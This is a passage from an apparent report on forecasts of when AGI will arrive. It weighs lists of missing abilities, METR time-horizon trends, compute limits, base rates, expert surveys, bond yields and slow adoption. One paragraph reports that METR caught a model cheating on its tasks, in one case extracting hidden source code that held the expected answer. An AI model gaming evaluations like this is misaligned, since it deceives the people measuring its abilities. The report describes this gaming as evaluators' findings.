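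These examples are not typical, however, because people remember the gaps that closed suddenly. Games and code are also easy to train on because a computer can easily check the results. Continual learning has been on the sceptics' lists since at least 2025 and remains on them. Demis Hassabis named it in April 2026 as an unsolved problem, along with memory and reasoning. In October he nevertheless said that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his date may not be purely a forecast. His list is much like Patel's, but his date is three or four years earlier, so the difference in dates must come from how quickly each man expects the gaps to close.

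The other objection is that commercial work may not need every human ability. OpenAI's Greg Brockman expects AGI to do almost any intellectual task on a computer but still fail at some things people find easy. A company can also arrange work around what AI lacks, for example by keeping written notes for a system that forgets. In the invented example, dropping the six-year gap would cut the time from about 9 years to about 5 if researchers worked on the others at the same time.

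A forecaster can leave out a missing ability only if what she is forecasting doesn't require it. Hassabis's January definition requires every cognitive ability, so a forecast that uses it can't leave any out. A forecast of when AI will automate AI research can leave out more, and Greenblatt expected that AI could do such research without learning from few examples as well as the best people do. Patel's experience suggests that a forecaster can leave out too much. In 2025 a model could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned what he wanted.

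Sceptics answer both objections by saying that each solved test reveals a further gap. ARC Prize has built three generations of tests on this principle and is considering how the next could measure open-ended invention and AI's ability to improve itself. The reply has some force, because if passing each test has so far exposed another weakness, any list of missing abilities is probably incomplete, and a forecaster who adds up only the gaps she can name will predict AGI too soon. But sceptics could still give this reply after AGI had arrived, because every system will have some weaknesses. The reply is useful only if they say in advance which tasks the gap will prevent AI from doing.

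Marcus did this at the end of 2024 in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten tasks for AI. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. Three days later he acknowledged that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This may well be fair, because we learn little about how far AI is from matching an ordinary office worker when it fails at tasks that most people couldn't do either. Forrester also accuses Marcus of helping to write a definition of AGI and then switching to this harder list, but he made the bet in 2024, before the definition by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors came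 out in 2025.

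## Estimates from trends and limits on compute

Forecasters who work from a list of missing abilities have to guess how long each one will take. Those who distrust such guesses often start from a quantity that researchers have measured for years. They extend the trend to a level that might count as AGI, then ask what could slow it down. Most use METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

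### METR's doubling times

METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of software tasks and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

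*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and fitted the trend again. The figures from METR (2026) show how much the answer depends on the first year of the fit (the yearly growth is calculated from them):

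| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The four-month doubling time that people usually quote is close to the middle row. The bottom row may best describe the present, but it is based on the fewest models.

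The new tasks also changed the trend, although the old and new fits used mostly the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but admits that they probably measure a slightly different trend.

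The suite has also become too easy for the best models. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. When a model completes almost every task, its 50% time horizon depends on a few failures. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 170 to 729. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

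Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to estimate. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

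Some forecasters work around the limit on measuring long horizons by inferring the horizon from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's series, which is reassuring, but the inference assumes that the old relationship still holds at horizons too long to measure.

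On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

### From three hours to a working year

Suppose that the best AI had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. The number of doublings it needs to reach some longer task is:

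doublings = log₂(length of the longer task / present horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 5.75 doublings away (log₂(167 / 3.1)). A year's work is about 2,000 hours, or 9.3 doublings away. Multiplying by the doubling time gives a date:

| Doubling time | A month's work | A year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
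| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |
| 4 months until January 2028, then 12 months | October 2028 | May 2032 |

In the last row, the horizon doubles five times by January 2028 and reaches 99 hours. The remaining 4.3 doublings then take a year each.

The projected dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting value. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would bring the dates based on a four-month doubling time forward by only about six weeks. Using seven months instead of four delays the date for a year's work by 28 months, and the slowdown from 2028 delays it by almost three years.

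The choice of threshold can matter as much. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI, and no measurement can settle the question. A forecaster who thinks an AGI should handle a project that takes one person ten years must add another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate. She may also want more than 80% reliability. Ord discusses two curves that fit METR's data about equally well but differ twentyfold on the length of task AI can complete 99% of the time. That gap is 4.3 doublings, which would take another 17 months at the same rate.

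All these dates depend on the trend keeping its shape. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. METR did not use an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. The good fit so far is therefore very weak evidence of when growth will slow.

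### Tidy tasks and real work

An AI with a time horizon of one working year on METR's tasks might still fail at much shorter office jobs, because METR's tasks are tidy and their results can be checked automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when their work was judged as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that progress on checkable tasks carries over only partly to work that requires judgement, though Newsroom America quotes no figures for converting them into a time horizon.

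Naam tries to measure the difference with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because it allows for researchers' ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on Epoch's index would be 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

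Part of this gap may come from how task length is measured. If the companies' estimates assume a colleague who knows the project and needs a tenth as long as METR's newcomers, that would explain a factor of ten and leave a gap of roughly threefold. Using an 80% success rate as the threshold also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's agents still complete nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, so their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and a small change in reliability greatly changes the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time.

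The success rate may also understate progress. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Those tasks could have been harder. Still, Naam's figures cover the work AI would have to do to speed up its own development, so a forecaster shouldn't ignore them.

A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 12.9 times to reach a year's work. That would happen by January 2031 if it doubled every four months, and by April 2034 if it doubled every seven. These dates are 1.5 to 2.5 years later than those in the table above. If Naam is right that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than METR's, the dates would be later still.

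### The price of more reinforcement learning

Toby Ord's argument about computing power, or compute, is the most detailed case for a slowdown. Developers can use more compute in three ways. They can pre-train a larger model to predict text. They can then apply more reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. They can also let the finished model think for longer each time someone uses it, which takes more run-time compute.

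Ord thinks gains from larger pre-training runs stalled in late 2024, and that developers have since relied on reinforcement learning (RL) and run-time compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares these two methods using OpenAI's published results. Raising the score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much run-time compute. The same gain through RL would have taken about 10,000 times as much training.

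At first, developers could scale up RL without adding much to total compute, because they were using so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times as much RL still uses only 10%. But once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. In July 2025, xAI suggested that it had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training in Grok 4.

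Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times as much reinforcement learning. For a model like Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original. The training run would use five years of the world's electricity.

That leaves run-time compute, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the model it was probably built on. On one mathematics benchmark, Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 points higher, and 28 of those points came from reasoning for up to 30 times as long.

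Ord also calculates what AI costs per hour of human work by dividing the price of a task by the time a person would need for it. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at the task length where it was cheapest, but $350 an hour near its full time horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. He warns that METR had only estimated OpenAI's prices, so the true figures may be several times lower. If the pattern holds, METR's trend shows what AI can do regardless of cost, and employers will have to wait for the price to fall.

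At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October 2026 at the prices customers pay, up from $1,500 in September, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The heaviest users, the top tenth, used about $23,000. This supports Ord only weakly, because researchers were also giving agents far more work, and total spending can rise while the cost of each task falls.

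In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute him. He also said that METR's time horizons might keep rising for a while, because METR doesn't limit what it spends on a test. Forecasters who want to check his argument should therefore track the cost of completing a task as well as its length. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also predicts that growth will slow, as early as 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute.

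Ord's argument is weak in assuming that RL will stay as inefficient as it was in 2024 and 2025. His ratio comes from a few charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models, and better training methods could change it. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that methods did improve, since the company's progress sped up and METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason.

### Money, chips and power

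Even if training becomes more efficient, developers can buy only so much compute. So far, revenue from customers has helped to pay for it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year. On those figures, money was becoming less of a constraint.

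Growth like that can't last long, whatever AI turns out to be worth. If an industry that spends, say, $500 billion a year triples its spending every year, four years later it will be spending about $40 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the whole world produces. AI would have to be transforming the economy by then to pay for itself, and if it isn't, the growth in spending has to slow.

Chips and electricity could run short sooner. AI companies could outbid other customers for existing chip production only until they were buying most of it. After that, supply would grow only as fast as manufacturers could build factories, which takes years. Data centres also need power stations and grid connections, and even a company with plenty of money can wait a long time for both.

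These limits are one way to justify the slow row of the table. If time horizons grow in step with compute, and growth in compute falls from fourfold to 1.6-fold a year, the doubling time of horizons would triple from four months to twelve. January 2028 is an arbitrary date for that change, and better algorithms could reduce the slowdown. The slowdown would delay a time horizon of one year's work by about three years, which is too little to turn a short timeline into a long one.

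### Ege Erdil's 2045

Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, so he must expect more than a modest slowdown. In the slow scenario, the horizon is 99 hours in January 2028. It would then have to double only once every four years to reach a year's work as late as 2045.

Naam's real-work figure makes 2045 easier to believe. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would grow to about 3.6 hours by January 2028 at four months per doubling. Reaching a year's work would then take another 9.1 doublings, which would end in mid-2045 if each took 23 months. That doubling time is more than three times as long as in METR's trend since 2019, but progress would still be far from stagnant.

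Erdil reasons from compute rather than from METR's series. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the major new abilities of the past decade had each come with an enormous increase in compute. He doubts that such increases can continue long past 2030, and he thinks full automation still requires several more abilities. He also expects AI researchers to need compute for their experiments, so in his view replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the limit.

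Erdil's argument combines a trend in compute with a count of the abilities AI still lacks. The count is the weaker part, because developers have closed some gaps within months without an enormous increase in compute. But Erdil is forecasting full automation, which a single remaining weakness could delay for years even if AI could already do most remote jobs. Ord notes that Erdil's forecast has moved earlier since 2023, while Kokotajlo's has moved later.

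### AI that speeds up its own development

The extrapolations so far leave out the possibility that AI shortens its own doubling time. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more research than the last.

A simple model shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. Let the first doubling take T months and each later one take q times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take:

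T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If T is four months and q is 0.9, the 9.3 doublings from May 2026 to a year's work take 25 months and end in June 2028. If q is 1.1, they take 57 months and end in February 2031. Whenever q is below 1, even an unlimited number of doublings would take a finite time, which is 40 months if q is 0.9. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but this is the mathematics behind predictions of an "intelligence explosion".

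Nobody has measured q. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This shows that the loop has begun to work there, but not that each doubling will be shorter than the last. If the doubling time fell from four months to two in October 2026 and then stayed at two, AI would reach a year's work in February 2028 without any explosion.

Naam is more sceptical about the speed-up itself. He points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence that compute wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check METR's claim because its *Independent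 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is partly redacted. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

OpenAI has published figures that allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. It asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of the team's compute.

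Suppose that research output equals staffᵃ × compute¹⁻ᵃ, a standard formula in economics. If losing 40% of staff reduces output as much as losing 30% of compute, 0.6ᵃ equals 0.7¹⁻ᵃ, so a is about 0.41. The agents then increase output by 23% (1 / 0.6^0.41), far below the 80% or so that METR's estimate implies for Anthropic. The formula is crude, and staff may misjudge how much their agents help, as the programmers in METR's trial did. But the result is close to the 17% by which OpenAI's progress over the past year exceeded the industry's earlier trend.

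OpenAI's staff also said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. As long as people supply most of the ideas, how fast they have them limits the loop, and faster AI coding will shorten the doubling time less and less. Some of the staff doubt that people will keep this role. One pre-training researcher thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but he was not at all sure that this would last.

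## Estimates from base rates, expert panels and markets

Forecasters who distrust extrapolated trends and lists of missing abilities can estimate a date without judging the technology themselves. They can count how long people have tried to build AGI, take the median of many experts' answers, or work out from bond prices what investors expect.

### Seventy years without AGI

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same each day but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The same reasoning works for failures. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is:

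m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to 1956. By the end of 2026 they had worked for 70 years without building AGI, at least by the stricter definitions, so the chance that they succeed by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or about 12%. The chance that they succeed reaches 50% by the end of 2097, 71 years after the end of 2026.

The estimate depends on when the count starts. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000, and someone who thinks nobody had a real chance of building AGI before then would start the count there and get 10/37, or 27%.

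Laplace's rule also has the more basic fault of implying that in 1956 the field had a 50% chance of building AGI in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson argued in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) that ambitious research almost never succeeds so quickly, and that a rule that starts with far too high a probability will still give too high a probability after decades of failure.

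He chose the first-year chance by looking at history instead. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build took a median of 75 years. On the other hand, inventions that changed work as much as AGI would have come less than once a century. From comparisons like these, all of which he considered weak, he settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 being reasonable. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the formula becomes:

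m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets N at 2, which gives a 12% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036. Setting N at 300 lowers that chance to 2.6% (10/379).

In this version, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. In Davidson's framework, a very low probability comes mostly from believing at the outset that AGI would take centuries. The broken promises since the 1950s, which sceptics sometimes cite as evidence that AGI must be far away, lower the probability only slightly.

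### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in 1960 did. Davidson allowed for this by redefining an attempt, in one version as each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3%. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many attempts as a year in an ordinary field (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043). The past 70 years then count as 174 ordinary years and the next ten as 25, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 5%.

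In another version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest model. Davidson's own figures, from 2021, are for AGI by the end of 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Computing power gives the highest figures because Davidson expected it to grow fast. He assumed its price would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that the most expensive training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Weighing all the versions together, he put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

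One objection is that AGI may require several steps, in which case early attempts had no chance of success. Davidson tried models with a sequence of steps and found that after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the work, raised a more damaging objection, doubting that a "first trial" of AGI is a clear enough event to have a probability. If it isn't, the most important number in the calculation has no basis.

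The method also ignores how close AI has come to AGI. It counts 2026, when GPT-6 Astra outplayed the typical person at unfamiliar games, as the same kind of failure as 1957. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. The omission may well make them too low now. His 8% is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about today's models, but anyone who has used one has reason to revise it.

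### Four groups and seven dates

Experts know about today's models, so their estimates should reflect that evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Metaculus combines predictions from its users, about 1,800 to 1,900 of them on each of its two main AGI questions. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

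| Who answered | When | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the standing panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Conference authors | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Conference authors | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
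| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Researchers polled by Cybernews | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | In three to five years |

The panel's question sets a high standard. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much as the professional. An AI that met this standard for lawyers, accountants and programmers but not for therapists would not count.

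If AGI is not assumed to arrive before 2100, the panel's median falls in the late 2050s. Under that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the probabilities are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These adjusted figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may not come from the same person.

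A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts in the panel's first surveys came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at about 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Even so, most of the panel's forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

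The dates in Metaculus's list of questions on AGI are much earlier, partly because the events are different. "Weakly general AI" has to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a reading test, and learn an old video game. The harder question also requires a longer Turing test and the assembly of a complicated model car. Neither milestone requires AI to do anyone's job, so the site's users could expect both by 2032 and still agree with the panel about 2050.

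Cybernews's definition is looser still. Of the 103 researchers it surveyed, 22% said that AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% said both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or will come within five years. The sample is too small and informal to be strong evidence, but it shows how many researchers will say AGI is here or close when the term is loosely defined.

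### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts' surveys are the best evidence on how wording affects forecasts, because the same organisation asked similar people about nearly the same event in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. When asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

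Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different dates. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about such a job may well give a later date.

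Estimates also depend on the form of answer requested. Half of the researchers, chosen at random, estimated the chance that the event would happen within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Because the groups were assigned at random, differences in knowledge of AI can't explain the gap.

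The published year also depends on statistical choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

These problems affect the dates themselves more than the trend. The forecast date for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The date for every occupation moved back from 2136 to 2164 between 2016 and 2022, then forward to 2098 by the end of 2024. The researchers answered nearly the same questions each time, so the fall since 2022 probably reflects a real change in their views.

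The latest survey was already old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Only 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers after removing people invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds researchers to survey. A developer can accurately quote the survey's date of 2042, and a sceptic its date of 2098.

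### What interest rates imply

Bond prices show what people expect when they have money at stake. The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In the Ramsey formula, a standard result in economics, it depends on how impatient people are and how fast they expect their consumption to grow:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is impatience, including the yearly risk of dying before spending the money, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years or to die before then, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. If investors expect AGI to bring either very fast growth or a catastrophe, real rates should therefore rise long before it arrives.

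Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, so the real rate is 3%. If investors became certain that AGI would arrive in ten years and raise growth to 10%, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 8.3% a year, because it would cover ten years at 3% and twenty at 11%. If they expected AGI in twenty years, it would have to pay about 5.7%.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2% when they wrote. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly.

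The argument works better against near certainty than against a moderate probability. If investors gave AGI in ten years a 50% chance, and expected ordinary growth otherwise, the 30-year bond in the example would pay about 4.7%. If they gave it a 12% chance, the figure from Laplace's rule, the bond would pay only a third of a percentage point more than if they expected no AGI. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a difference that small. The formula also predicts the level of rates poorly, since even without AGI the example gives 3%, well above the actual rate in early 2023.

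In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided the problem of levels by studying how American bond yields changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If the Ramsey reasoning is right, investors had either lowered their forecasts of growth or come to think extreme outcomes less likely. But a release should move yields only if it surprises people, so a fall could mean investors had expected an even better model. There were also few releases to study, and other economic news came out in the same weeks.

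Expected growth may also fail to raise rates if bond investors don't expect to share in it. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push rates down. Even an investor who is sure that AGI is coming can't easily correct the market. She could bet against long-term bonds, but she might lose money for years before other investors agreed with her, and if she expected a catastrophe she would have no use for the profit. A rise in rates would be just as hard to interpret, because AI companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can push rates up even if nobody expects AGI.

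### The panels' record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.42 for Amodei's forecast about code.

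The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel also underestimated progress in programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the panel's median expert expected the best model of 2026 to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, but that a model had already scored 33%.

The clearest miss was on METR's time horizons. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

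Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, so the experts' forecast for 2026 in effect extended METR's older trend. But they did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which implies that after reaching 3.4 hours the horizon would double only about once every three years. The superforecasters, who said 2028, expected a much milder slowdown. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from the level measured in May to eight hours in less than six months. Unless the experts had good reasons to expect progress to nearly stop in 2027, their forecast of 2030 was too cautious even when they made it.

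Experts have sometimes been too cautious, but they also seem to have expected some advances too soon. In 2016, AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 18 tasks. Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates for 15 of them, although they were not the same people.

How far a short-term forecasting error should move a date for AGI depends on its cause. Mythos Preview reached the level experts had forecast for the end of 2026 about seven months early. If progress then returned to the pace they expected, their 2050 date for AGI would also move about seven months earlier. If they misjudged the pace itself, the date would move much more. Suppose an expert expected AGI to take 24 years with METR's time horizons doubling every seven months, but they actually double every four. Her date would move from 2050 to about 2040. If only half of those 24 years depended on the kind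 of progress METR measures, it would move to about 2045.

All three forecasts missed in the same direction, which suggests that the panels misjudged the pace of progress rather than just the timing of one model. But surprising results attract the most attention, so these misses may not be typical of the panels' forecasts. They also all concern mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest, while the panel's definition of AGI includes the work of therapists and hospital managers.

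## Estimates from slow adoption

A capable AI system changes little until people use it. Some sceptics therefore focus more on when AI will change society or the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, which is called transformative AI, than on when a laboratory will first have a system capable of this. They expect decades to pass between the two events because earlier technologies spread slowly even after they worked.

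The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they reject the label of sceptic, and they give no date for AGI. They predict slow change even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

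### From a method to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Reliability and the "last mile" of making a product work |
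| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Benchmarks measure methods, but people often use them to predict what will happen at the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests legal knowledge more than the practical skills a lawyer needs. Products also have to be reliable in unusual situations. The magazine Prospect gives two of the authors' examples: hospital software for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which kept encountering situations their developers had not expected.

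Once a product works, people still have to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan cites an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. The productivity range is a quarter of the hours range, so the estimate is based on AI making people 25% more productive while they use it. If AI doubled their output in those hours, productivity would still rise by no more than 3.5%. Large productivity gains would require people to use AI for far more of the working day.

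Adaptation is the slowest stage because it requires many people to change together. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners rearranged the machines and the work around electricity. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, although its drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down. In legal work, competition can cancel the gains, for instance if both sides in a lawsuit file more documents.

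### Why they deny that AGI is a milestone

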